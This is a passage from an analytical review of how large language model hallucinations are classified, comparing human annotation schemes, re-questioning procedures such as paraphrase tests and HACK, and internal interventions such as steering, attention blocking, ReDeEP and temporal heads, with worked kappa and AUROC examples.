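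By contrast, when models wrote programs that imported packages missing from the Python Package Index, the researchers found many of the missing names in the text collections, from 38% for OLMo to 72% for Llama-3-70B. A few of the names belonged to deprecated packages, and others belonged to real packages that have a different name in the index. For example, programmers install the rest_framework library as djangorestframework. Generic names such as my_class would probably turn up in almost any large collection of web pages, so a match is weak evidence that the model learned the name there.

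An invented package name that occurs in the training data is a fabrication by the ordinary definition, because the package does not exist, but it is a Type B error in HALoGEN, which defines fabrication by what the training data contains. Annotators using the two schemes could therefore label the same error differently even if they agree on all the facts.

Most annotators could not use HALoGEN's types at all, because they could not search the model's training data. Of the eight models in the package test, only OLMo had publicly disclosed training data. The researchers searched public web collections as stand-ins, C4 for the Llama models and OpenWebText for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they acknowledge that this limits the accuracy of their attributions. Annotators of closed models would face the same obstacle with the training-data definition in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025).

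In the chief executive case, training data that ended before March 2026 would contain many articles naming A and none announcing B, which points to Type B. Later data could contain both, which would make the error both Type A and Type B. An outsider can't tell which applies. Even someone with a complete copy of the data couldn't tell whether the model had misread the release. Ravichander and colleagues treat errors about supplied text as a separate source of hallucination.

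### One label or several

The answer about the chief executive is an outdated fact, a context misreading and a misgrounding. All three errors are in the same few words, so annotators can't separate them by marking different spans. Guidelines can either rank the categories and have annotators choose the highest-ranked one that fits, or have annotators record every category that fits.

Magesh and colleagues in effect use a ranking, since they assess citations only in answers that are otherwise correct. One possible ranking of the four categories is fabrication, context misreading, misgrounding, then outdated fact. The chief executive answer would then count once, as a context misreading. If outdated fact came first, it would count as an outdated fact instead. If annotators could assign several labels, this one wrong answer would add one to each of three categories.

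Suppose 100 errors include 40 that fit the same three categories as the chief executive answer, 30 that are only outdated facts and 30 that are only context misreadings. If two annotators have no rule and each picks one fitting label at random for the 40 mixed cases, they will agree on about 73 of the 100 errors, with a kappa of about 0.56, even though neither has overlooked anything. Ranking the categories or recording every label that fits would bring kappa to 1.

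But suppose the second annotator doesn't open the supplied document in 10 of the mixed cases and so notices only the outdated fact.

| Procedure | First annotator's counts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking with context misreading first | 70 context misreadings, 30 outdated facts | 0.78 |
| Ranking with outdated fact first | 30 context misreadings, 70 outdated facts | 1.00 |
| Every label that fits | 70 context misreadings, 70 outdated facts, 40 misgroundings | 0.78 for context misreading, 1.00 for outdated fact, 0.78 for misgrounding |

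The perfect kappa in the second row is misleading. The second annotator missed a contradiction in 10 cases, but the ranking hid this because both annotators stopped at "outdated fact". The choice of ranking also changes the share of outdated facts from 30% to 70%, and misgrounding disappears from the counts under either ranking. A reader who saw only the published breakdown might conclude that the model's citations were fine.

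Recording every label avoids these problems but produces 180 labels for 100 errors, so researchers must report the number of errors separately. Such totals can differ widely. *Mata v. Avianca* is one case in Charlotin's court database, but its entry lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one of false quotation and seven of misrepresentation. These labels may belong to different passages.

*CiteAudit*'s compound category would let annotators give the chief executive answer a single "multiple faults" label and agree easily, but the label would not record which faults they had found.

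For research, recording every label is usually better, because a researcher can apply any ranking to the full labels later but can't recover the missing labels from a ranked set. Recording every label takes more work, however. Annotators must make every comparison for every error, including the long search that fabrication requires, while a ranking lets them stop at the first category that fits.

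### Proposals for a medical-style classification

Two papers from 2026 borrow more directly from medicine. In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) proposes diagnostic criteria, inspired by DSM-III, for five "syndromes" of AI models. Each set lists required features, exclusions and competing diagnoses. The main example, Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome, applies when a model's instructions conflict with the tendencies it acquired in training. None of the five syndromes corresponds to a type of factual error, and hallucination appears only as an observable sign.

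Jeong writes that this structure ensures that two independent clinicians examining the same data would reach the same diagnosis, but the paper does not test that claim. Jeong reports that the criteria had been applied to one case report, and that nobody had measured agreement between raters on a related index of model temperament. Jeong also changed the diagnosis in the case report from a disorder to a trait with some vulnerabilities, after deciding that stress test results were not enough to establish a disorder.

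The companion paper, Jeong's *M-CARE* (2026), sets out a 13-section format for case reports and applies it to 20 cases. It groups them by presumed mechanism instead of by symptom because the same symptom can have different causes, which is also true of factual errors. One model may hallucinate because its training data were wrong and another because it was instructed to answer regardless of confidence. But the mechanism in most of the reports is an interpretation. Eight of the 20 cases come from a single agent's accounts of its own behaviour, and only one comes from an experiment that changed a single variable.

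M-CARE allows a case to have several labels, so its five categories contain 21 entries for 20 cases, with Shell Rigidity Syndrome listed twice. Jeong acknowledges that a single research group documented every case and that no other group has replicated any. The paper reports no test in which two people independently diagnosed the same case.

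## Classifying errors by questioning the model again

Annotators who follow written rules see only one answer, but a researcher with access to the model can ask the question again. If the model answers correctly when the question is reworded, missing knowledge is an unlikely cause of the error. Several recent studies classify errors in this way. A person still has to recognise a correct answer but doesn't have to judge the type of error from how a wrong answer looks.

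### Rewording the question

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, start with a question that a model has answered wrongly and classify the error in four steps:

1. They ask the question again in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints. They combine each paraphrase with several instructions, such as to answer with a short phrase, and with five decoding settings, which control how much randomness goes into the choice of words.
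2. If any attempt produces the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion.
3. If no attempt is right but the model admits doubt in at least one, the label is expressed uncertainty.
4. If every attempt is wrong and none admits doubt, the error is a confabulation.

The three instructions bring the total to 450 attempts per question. The paper defines hallucination as confident incorrectness, so it counts only semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations.

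The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false memories that patients produce to fill gaps, without meaning to deceive. A model that names a company's former chief executive as the current one, however the question is worded, is confabulating in this sense but not fabricating, because the person exists.

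The labels apply to a question and a model, not to the particular answer a user received. These invented cases show what can follow from that:

| Original answer | 30 further attempts | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29 wrong, 1 right | Semantic illusion |
| Wrong | 30 wrong | Confabulation |
| Wrong | 29 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | Expressed uncertainty |
| "I don't know" | 29 wrong, 1 right | Semantic illusion |

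The third case is labeled as not a hallucination, although the user got a confident falsehood, and the fourth is labeled as a hallucination, although the user got an honest admission.

### How stable the labels are

Kim and colleagues tested the procedure on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using short factual questions. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed with labels based on all 30 at a kappa of about 0.8.

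This kappa measures the test's stability by comparing a short version with a long one. It is not comparable with the kappas for human annotators, because no two people independently assigned error types. The short version's ten paraphrases were also among the long version's 30, so the two versions shared evidence. Comparing two separate sets of ten would be a stricter check.

Testing more paraphrases can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, because one right answer is enough to make it a semantic illusion. For Llama, the median semantic illusion drew a right answer on 13% of attempts, or about 4 in 30. If the model answered 30 paraphrases once each and got four right, a random ten of them would include none of those four 18% of the time, and a test using only those ten would wrongly label the error a confabulation. Kim and colleagues therefore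 treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on how often the model cannot access the knowledge.

More attempts also mean more lucky guesses. If a model gives the right answer by chance 2% of the time, it has an 18% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and a 45% chance in 30. Lucky guesses are especially likely on questions with few plausible answers, such as which ocean contains a certain trench. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable on average, which rules out accidental hints but not lucky guesses.

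The labels also depend heavily on the instructions. When all the instructions simply asked for an answer, 36% of errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. After the researchers added one instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%.

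About nine in ten confabulations therefore disappeared, although the models had not changed. A single admission of doubt in any attempt moves a question out of the category. Kim and colleagues accept that their labels are diagnostics and not intrinsic properties of a model. Two laboratories using different instructions could report very different confabulation rates for the same model.

### Whether the two types respond to different remedies

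Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors to test whether errors in the same category respond to the same methods. Similarly, a psychiatric diagnosis is more likely to be valid if patients who share it respond to the same treatment. Seven of the 14 methods rely on signs of uncertainty. These seven corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and 4% of the confabulations they flagged.

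One objection is that this result is circular, because a confabulation is by definition an error that no change of wording, instruction or decoding setting has fixed, so methods that make similar changes can be expected to fail. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question, never the paraphrases or the labels. The gap also appeared for methods that do no rewording, including some that alter the model's internal processing.

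The reply shows that the labels did not leak into the test and that the definition did not guarantee the result. But the way the researchers selected the two groups could still produce a gap. For the median semantic illusion, asking the question again in a randomly chosen wording gets a right answer 13% of the time from Llama and 17% from Gemma. For a confabulation, no wording in the same set gets a right answer. A "remedy" that merely asked again would therefore appear to work on semantic illusions but not on confabulations. The actual methods did better than that on semantic illusions, although comparing their average results with a median is only a rough test.

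The two types may be the easy and hard ends of one scale. To test this, researchers could group errors by the share of attempts that were right and plot each group's correction rate. If the rate fell smoothly towards zero, a single scale of difficulty would explain the gap. A sharp drop between questions with one or two right answers and questions with none would be better evidence for two types.

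Methods that supply outside knowledge provide a less circular test, because the labelling procedure added no information. They corrected about 20% of confabulations, far more than the other methods. But they still corrected more semantic illusions than confabulations, which is unexpected if confabulations are errors in which the model merely lacks a fact. Kim and colleagues suggest that the methods often failed to supply the missing fact. This is plausible, and researchers could check it by counting how often the added text contained the right answer.

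### An audit of definitions

Kim and colleagues also examined 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 32 (35%) restricted the term to confident or plausible errors. Another 36, including HALoGEN, ANAH and HalluLens, applied it to any factual error, 19 to output unfaithful to a source and four to output that contradicts itself.

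The choice of definition affects how many errors count as hallucinations, as well as how errors are sorted into types. In the experiment that allowed "I don't know", 32% of the wrong answers would count as hallucinations under the broad factual definition but not under Kim and colleagues' definition.

The researchers surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Asked which dimensions matter most for classifying hallucinations, 19 chose whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it. The group is small, but its answers suggest that researchers want categories based on causes, even though most annotation schemes describe text.

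Few papers test for that distinction. The audit found that 48 of the 91 papers needed outside knowledge or retraining for at least part of their solution. In 41 of those, the researchers either did not check whether the errors persisted after a change of wording or worked on a problem where the check did not apply.

### Errors made with and without the knowledge

A single right answer is weak evidence that a model knows something. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, set a stricter standard by asking three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each question six times. They concluded that a model had the knowledge if all six answers matched the reference answer, and that it lacked the knowledge if none did. They excluded the questions in between, which made up less than 6% of the total. Kim and colleagues would count one correct answer in six as evidence of accessible knowledge,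 but Simhi and colleagues would exclude that question.

They then looked for errors on questions the models could answer by placing a short passage before each question and asking again. Some passages were instructions to be accurate, some imitated a personality, and one described a student who only needed to pass a test. With these passages, the models got between 4% and 14% of the questions wrong. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

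Simhi and colleagues also tested how stable the classifications were when they varied the settings of the knowledge test, such as the amount of randomness and the number of answers. Across eight versions, the classifications agreed 92% to 94% of the time on average, a kappa of roughly 0.85. Agreement fell to about 80%, a kappa of roughly 0.6, when one version left out the worked examples that normally came before the question.

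The researchers also checked the split using steering, which changes a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) while it answers. They subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right answers, and treated the difference as a direction towards correct answers. They then added a multiple of it to 48 of the model's attention heads, components that pass information between words. Steering supplies no facts about the question, so it should help only where the model already has the knowledge.

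The results fit that prediction. Simhi and colleagues report that, across experiments, steering corrected 7% to 23% of errors in the group with the knowledge and 2% to 7% in the group without it. It left at least 93% of correct answers correct. However, the gap between the groups was small for Gemma in the experiment with the student on one set of questions, where steering corrected 7% of errors in the first group and 5% in the second.

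This is better evidence than a second round of questions would have been, because it comes from a different kind of test. But it is only evidence of a difference between groups, and can't be used to classify a single error. More than three quarters of the errors in the first group remained after steering, even though the model could answer all of those questions without the added passage.

Part of the difference may also arise simply because the model had answered the questions in the first group correctly six times out of six, so almost any disturbance might push it back to its usual answer. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would show how much of the effect depends on the direction. A score of zero out of six also does not prove that the knowledge is missing. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode a fact and still consistently fail to produce it.

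Two further results show that the text of an answer is of little help in classifying the error. Even when two models both had the knowledge, they mostly went wrong on different questions, with an overlap of 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means identical sets. An annotator who read "Arctic fox" in answers from two models would label both errors the same way, even if only one model had the knowledge. Confidence is not a reliable guide either, since 9% to 43% of the errors made despite knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

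The researchers deliberately provoked these errors, and they acknowledge that naturally occurring errors may have different triggers and properties. They also counted any answer that did not exactly match the reference as wrong. In a check of 40 such answers, only one was essentially correct, so the strict matching probably matters less.

### Larger models

Both studies used small open models for their main tests, and larger models may lack knowledge less often. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separated facts a model had not encoded from facts it had encoded but could not recall. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest when the study appeared, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts tested. They failed to recall 26% to 34% when answering directly, and 11% to 12% when they could reason first.

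If those results hold more widely, missing knowledge explains only a small share of strong models' errors about established facts. The 36% confabulation rate for Llama and Gemma would then be a poor estimate for newer systems. But the proportions depend on the questions, since no model can have encoded an event that happened after its training ended.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. Each of their 2,925 questions gives a description that broadly fits two scientists, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. Their example describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. Asked to choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, a model might still pick Einstein because his name appears so often next to the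 theory in its training data.

Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately, and many errors came from models that had answered those questions correctly. This is good evidence that the models had the facts and failed to use them, but it does not show why. Hu and colleagues think common associations overpower the decisive detail, though they describe this as an interpretation of the answers, not an observation of the models' internals.

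### Choosing the error type in advance

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, fix the expected type of error before the model answers. Their 3,000 questions fall into four equal groups:

| The question asks about | An unsuitable answer would |
|---|---|
| An invented person, place, organisation, concept or work | Supply details of something that does not exist |
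| An event after the model's training ended | Give an old or invented answer |
| An obscure but true fact | Guess wrongly |
| A value blacked out in a supplied document | Supply a value that the document does not contain |

With this design, annotators do not need to agree on types, but the question does not fully determine the type of error. A model asked who won an election held after its training ended could name the previous winner, which resembles an outdated fact, or invent a candidate. A model that fills in a blacked-out value adds to the document without contradicting it, so under a rule that excludes additions, the error would not be a context misreading. When the question introduces a nonexistent person, such as the fictional Judge Wilgarten, the user has supplied part of the fabrication.

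Şenol and colleagues scored 14 models on how often they held back, how often they avoided false statements and how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. Models that did well on invented entities also tended to do well on recent events and obscure facts, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95. Scores on the document questions had almost no correlation with scores on the other three groups (−0.21 to 0.02). Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented entities and first on documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented entities and eleventh on documents.

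A general tendency to guess may cause the first three kinds of error, while recognising a gap in a document may be a separate ability. That would be evidence against the view that fabrications and outdated facts have distinct mechanisms. But correlations across models cannot establish this. Four Claude models had the highest overall scores, so the pattern may partly reflect how one company trains its models. The models also differed least on the document questions, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The researchers caution that with only 14 models, the weak correlations do not prove independence.

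The document questions had the best control. For a subset of them, Şenol and colleagues restored the missing value and asked again. The models declined to answer 96.6% of the time when the value was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was present, so they were not simply refusing regardless of the document's contents. The other three groups had no such control, so a model that declined to describe an invented institute might have declined to describe a real one too.

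Two people independently coded 560 of the responses for whether the model had declined, hedged, or answered correctly or incorrectly without hedging, and reached a kappa of 0.913. They did not code the type of error. The study's automatic classifier reached a kappa of only 0.414 against the final human labels and was especially poor at recognising hedges. In Kim and colleagues' test too, missing a single hedge can cause an answer that expressed uncertainty to be labelled a confabulation.

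### How these classes cut across the four categories

Fabrication, misgrounding, context misreading and outdated fact can each occur whether or not the model has the relevant knowledge. The table gives invented examples about a chief executive, A, and A's successor, B.

| Category | The right answer appears when the researcher asks differently | The right answer never appears |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The model invents a title for a paper but gives the real title in reply to another wording | The model invents a title every time |
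| Misgrounding | The model cites the wrong case for a legal rule but names the right one when asked for it separately | The model never links the rule to the right case |
| Context misreading | The model reads A as the new chief executive, but names B when the question is reworded | The model names A however the question is worded |
| Outdated fact | The model names A, although its training data included B's appointment and another wording brings out B | The model's training ended before the appointment |

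Outdated facts are the only type of error for which we can strongly predict the effect of rewording the question. If a fact changed after training ended and no document supplies the newer fact, rewording should not produce the correct answer, except by luck. Kim and colleagues give this as an example of how confabulations arise. But if the training data includes the change, an outdated answer could belong to either class.

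The experiments provide almost no evidence about misgrounding or context misreading. Kim et al. and Simhi et al. asked for short answers from memory, so their models had no document to misread and no source to cite. Citations would also be harder to test by questioning the model again, because several sources may support the same claim and the researcher would have to check each new one.

None of these studies had annotators sort the same errors into the four categories. Doing so would show whether the labels predict anything about what the model knows. If 80% of fabrications but only 20% of context misreadings persisted however the question was worded, an annotator's label would give an engineer useful information about the cause. If both figures were 50%, the label would not help, even if annotators assigned it reliably.

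Rewording the question would not settle the chief executive case either, because some wordings might lead the model to answer B whether it had misread the press release or overridden it with a stored fact. A more specific test would replace the company and both executives with invented ones. The model has no stored facts about them, so if it now answers correctly, stored knowledge probably caused the original error. If it still names the departing executive, it probably misreads announcements of this kind. The inference is imperfect because the new names may change how the model reads the text. To test the original release directly, researchers would have to intervene inside the model, such as by blocking its attention to the release while it answers.

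## Classifying errors by intervening inside the model

Researchers who can run a model on their own computers can change one part of its computation while it answers and see whether the answer changes. Such interventions can separate errors that read alike. If a model answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago and that Brenda Johnston, an obscure person, was born in Portland, an annotator would describe both errors as a wrong city. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use these examples to argue that models can reach such answers in different ways. Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so that answer draws on something the model learned about him, while "Portland" has little to do with Johnston.

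### How a model recalls a fact

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each token as a long list of numbers called its hidden state. These states pass through a stack of layers, usually about 30 in the models discussed here. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then adjusts each token's state separately. Feed-forward networks appear to store much of what the model learned in training. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final state.

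Cheang and colleagues start from a 2023 account of how models complete a sentence such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of":

1. **Build up the subject.** Early layers add information about Obama to the hidden states of his name.
2. **Pass it forward.** Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, "of".
3. **Extract the attribute.** Upper layers pick out "Honolulu" from everything that has arrived.

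### Errors that depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues gave two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 unfinished sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. When a model answered wrongly, they blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities shifted. They called the error an associated hallucination if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

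| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's errors, but this share depends on the threshold. The threshold is the average shift for correct answers, which is demanding because many correct answers must fall below it (half of them, if the shifts are spread symmetrically). A lower threshold would count more errors as associated, but the paper gives counts for only one threshold. It also doesn't show whether the shifts form two clusters or a continuous range. If the range is continuous, the boundary is a convention, like the five symptoms that the St. Louis psychiatrists required for depression.

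Cheang and colleagues then intervened at each of the three steps. Associated errors responded much as correct answers did, while unassociated errors responded less. The attention intervention merely repeats the labelling procedure, as they acknowledge. They regard the other two, which corrupted the hidden states of the subject and of the last token, as independent confirmation. The subject test is less independent than it looks, because information about the subject can reach the last token only through attention. If blocking that attention barely changes an answer, corrupting the subject should barely change it either.

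Popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, is a better check because it was not used in the labelling. For the least-viewed people, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most-viewed people, 52% were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of errors about the least-viewed people and 29% of errors about the most-viewed. That makes sense if a model needs a lot of training text about someone to learn a misleading association.

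### Whether the two types behave differently

The researchers also tested whether detectors could tell each type of error from correct answers. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the results for LLaMA.

| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
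|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden states of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.46 to 0.63 for associated errors and 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether the answer is true.

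Part of the gap follows from how they formed the groups. They classified an error as associated if it depended on the subject at least as much as the average correct answer did, so any detector that responds to this dependence will have difficulty distinguishing associated errors from correct answers. A fairer test would compare unassociated errors with correct answers that also fell below this threshold. The score of 0.69 shows that the last token's hidden state contains some information about whether an associated answer is right.

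Refusal training tests whether the two types respond to the same remedy. The researchers trained LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions that it had answered wrongly while keeping its answers to 1,000 that it had answered correctly. They then tested it on new questions:

| Errors used in training | Refused: unassociated errors | Refused: associated errors | Refused: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
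| Associated | 23.5% | 33% | Not given in the text |

After training to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, the model refused those that had led to associated errors about as often as questions it had answered correctly. This is good evidence that unassociated errors share something that associated errors lack. The evidence that associated errors form a single kind is weaker, because training on 1,000 of them taught the model to refuse only a third of new ones. Like the steering in *HACK*, the experiment distinguishes groups of errors more convincingly than it classifies individual ones.

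These types don't correspond to any of the four categories. A wrong date of birth, for example, fits none of them. A wrongly named father could be an invented person or a real one, and the study does not separate the two.

### An earlier division by the step that failed

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) had already sorted errors by the step of recall that seemed to fail. They tested Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J, three open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, on fill-in-the-blank questions with a single right answer. They used the logit lens, which converts a layer's output directly into a ranking of possible next words, to see what each layer had retrieved.

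Yu and colleagues called an error an extraction error if the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer while the model processed the subject. They concluded that the model had retrieved the answer in these cases but failed to select it. They called all other errors enrichment errors, meaning that the model had failed to build up information about the subject. Extraction errors made up 78% of errors for Llama-2, 70% for Pythia and 33% for GPT-J.

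The 1% rule is lenient. Llama-2 has 32 layers, and if the rankings were random and independent, about 28% of right answers would pass in at least one layer by chance. The layers are not independent, which would lower that figure, but some extraction errors may still be cases where the model had not retrieved the answer in any useful sense.

Yu and colleagues tested the division between enrichment and extraction errors by intervening inside the model. They added random noise to the subject until the model ranked the right answer above the wrong one, then swapped the outputs of individual components between the original and noisy runs. Feed-forward networks in the lower layers had most of the effect on enrichment errors, and attention in the upper layers had most of the effect on extraction errors. Extraction errors were also easier to correct with noise, which failed to produce the right answer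 45% of the time, compared with 86% for enrichment errors. They write that models were less certain when they made enrichment errors, but the averages they report differ slightly in the opposite direction.

Yu and colleagues asked whether the right answer was available inside the model, while Cheang and colleagues asked whether the wrong answer depended on the subject, so their categories can overlap. For example, a model that has often read about Obama's life in Chicago, but never about his birth, could make an error that is an enrichment error by Yu and colleagues' test and associated by Cheang and colleagues' test.

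A program that follows either procedure will give the same label every time, so these labels are more repeatable than human ones. But two reasonable procedures may sort the same errors differently. Researchers could apply both to one set of errors and calculate kappa between the two sets of labels. A low value would mean that at least one procedure does not identify the main mechanisms, or that errors have several causes.

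### Errors with a supplied text

When a user supplies a document, a model can get the right answer from the document or from memory. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied how models use these two sources. They used RAGTruth, a hand-labelled collection of responses based on supplied documents, and designed two scores. The context score measures how closely the output resembles the parts of the document that an attention head attends to. The knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the predicted words, to estimate how much stored knowledge the network adds.

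In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. The heads most closely related to hallucination tended to be copying heads, which carry words from one place to another. Knowledge scores in the later layers were higher for hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues attribute the errors to the model losing information from the document and adding too much stored knowledge. They found that the model usually attended to the right information but then lost it while writing.

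To test causation, the researchers disturbed the attention of copying heads and amplified the later feed-forward networks while the model processed truthful responses. Both changes reduced the probability of those responses more than similar changes to other components did, which shows that these components help produce truthful responses. Because the researchers ran this test on responses that were already correct, it doesn't show that a failure in these components caused any particular error in the collection.

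Their correction method is a more direct test. It strengthens the copying heads and weakens the later feed-forward networks when a response looks likely to be false. GPT-4o judged the results and found somewhat fewer hallucinations. But the method makes both changes at once, so an improvement doesn't show which fault was responsible. The detector similarly combines the two scores into one, so it predicts whether a response is false but not why. On RAGTruth, the better version for each model reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82.

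Testing the two adjustments separately would help classify errors such as the chief executive answer. If strengthening the copying heads corrected the error and weakening stored knowledge did not, the model had probably lost information from the press release. If only weakening stored knowledge corrected it, that would suggest the model had overridden the release. Often, though, either adjustment might work, because the two sources compete and a small change in the strength of either could decide the answer.

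*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) examines that competition more closely by comparing 31 models on prompts that contradict a memorised fact, for example by naming London as Poland's capital. Models tended to favour the memorised answer more when they were larger or when the subject was mentioned more frequently, although model families varied a lot. The popularity of a subject therefore seems to matter both when a model ignores a document and when it makes an associated error from memory. A strong stored association might contribute to both, but the comparisons do not test this directly. Hu and colleagues also cite LUMINA, a 2026 method that, like *ReDeEP*, measures how much a model uses supplied text and internal knowledge.

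Hu and colleagues found a related problem in stronger models, though they did not intervene on the internals. One of their questions asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and many models recommend walking, although the car has to get there too. On 500 everyday questions with a similar tempting but impossible option, error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. The researchers again attribute the errors to a common association, this time between short distances and walking. The errors show that models can fail to use information in the prompt, though they are not quite context misreadings, since "walk" doesn't contradict any sentence in it.

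### Outdated answers and time-specific recall

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for parts of a model that handle dates. They estimated which connections the model needed to complete prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was". A few attention heads appeared in almost all the networks of connections for year-specific facts but in none of those for timeless facts, such as the colour of a fruit's flesh. Park and colleagues call these temporal heads.

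| Model | Year-specific facts, before and after | Timeless facts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The table shows the average probability of the right answer before and after the researchers disabled one or two temporal heads. The effect is specific to dates but modest, so other components must also contribute. In one example, Park and colleagues took the output of a temporal head from prompts the model had handled well and added it to a prompt the model had got wrong. The answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, which was correct for that year.

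Those prompts specify a year, but users who get outdated answers have often asked about the present without giving a date. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied this situation with 8,746 changes of political leaders, chief executives, chairs and coaches. They compared the probabilities that four open models gave to the old and new people in each role. If the old name was more probable without a date but the new one was more probable after a cue such as "As of 2024", they concluded that the model had stored both facts and favoured the older one. They excluded cases where the new name was still too improbable with the cue.

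A short date prefix produced the newer answer in 61% to 81% of the cases that met these conditions. The researchers had selected those cases because a very similar cue worked, which makes the high rate less impressive. In another test, they copied the last token's hidden state from a run with a date into a run without one. At the most effective layer, this changed the answer in 72% to 85% of cases. In two of the four models, that layer was at or next to the top of the network, where the copied state already largely determines the next word. The result helps to show where the model determines its answer, but doesn't explain why it tends to give the older one.

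A third experiment had a better control. Hossain and colleagues calculated the average change that a date cue makes to the hidden states and added it to runs without a date. They compared this with a random change of the same size:

| Model | Newer answer after date-related change | Newer answer after random change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 29% | 24% |
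| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 31% |

The direction of the change clearly matters for the Qwen models but makes a much smaller difference for the other two. Many of those two models' answers appear to have been so close to a tie that almost any disturbance could reverse them.

Such stored conflicts explain only a minority of the outdated preferences in the study. Each model gave the old holder a higher probability than the new one in 53% to 54% of all records. By a rough calculation from the published counts, only 2% to 13% of those cases met the conditions for a conflict. In many of the rest, the model may never have learned the newer fact well enough to produce it. A model that knew neither name would also favour the old one about half the time. The researchers could not reliably identify conflicts without testing each question with a date, because their automatic detector had an AUROC of only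 0.47 to 0.66.

The same outdated answer can also have different causes in different models. Hossain and colleagues found 1,287 facts with a stored conflict in at least one of four models, but only six with a conflict in all four.

### Outdated and invented answers compared

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of wrong answer about posts whose holders had changed since a model's training. Stale recall names a past holder, and confabulation names someone who never held the post. In six open models, they traced how much each layer's feed-forward network contributed to the answer. The patterns for the two errors were very similar, with correlations of 0.82 to nearly 1.

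Yet a simple classifier using the hidden states could separate them with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. These findings are compatible because a model can send different information along the same route. A comparison with correct answers would help show whether the shared pattern is typical of errors or of any answer to such questions.

The classifier's success doesn't establish that stale and confabulated answers have different mechanisms either. It read the hidden state at the first meaningful token of the answer, when the model had already begun to write a name. Names of past holders may be more familiar to the model, and the classifier could have detected that difference. Model certainty was also higher for stale answers than for confabulated ones, which could have helped the classifier separate them.

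Elbadry and colleagues tested whether models use some of this internal information. They found a direction in the hidden states that distinguished stale answers from correct ones, then removed it. None of 300 answers from Llama-2 changed, and fewer than 10% changed in two other models. Strengthening the direction made the stale answer less probable but had a similar effect on correct and confabulated answers. A classifier can therefore find information in a model that has little effect on the model's ordinary answers.

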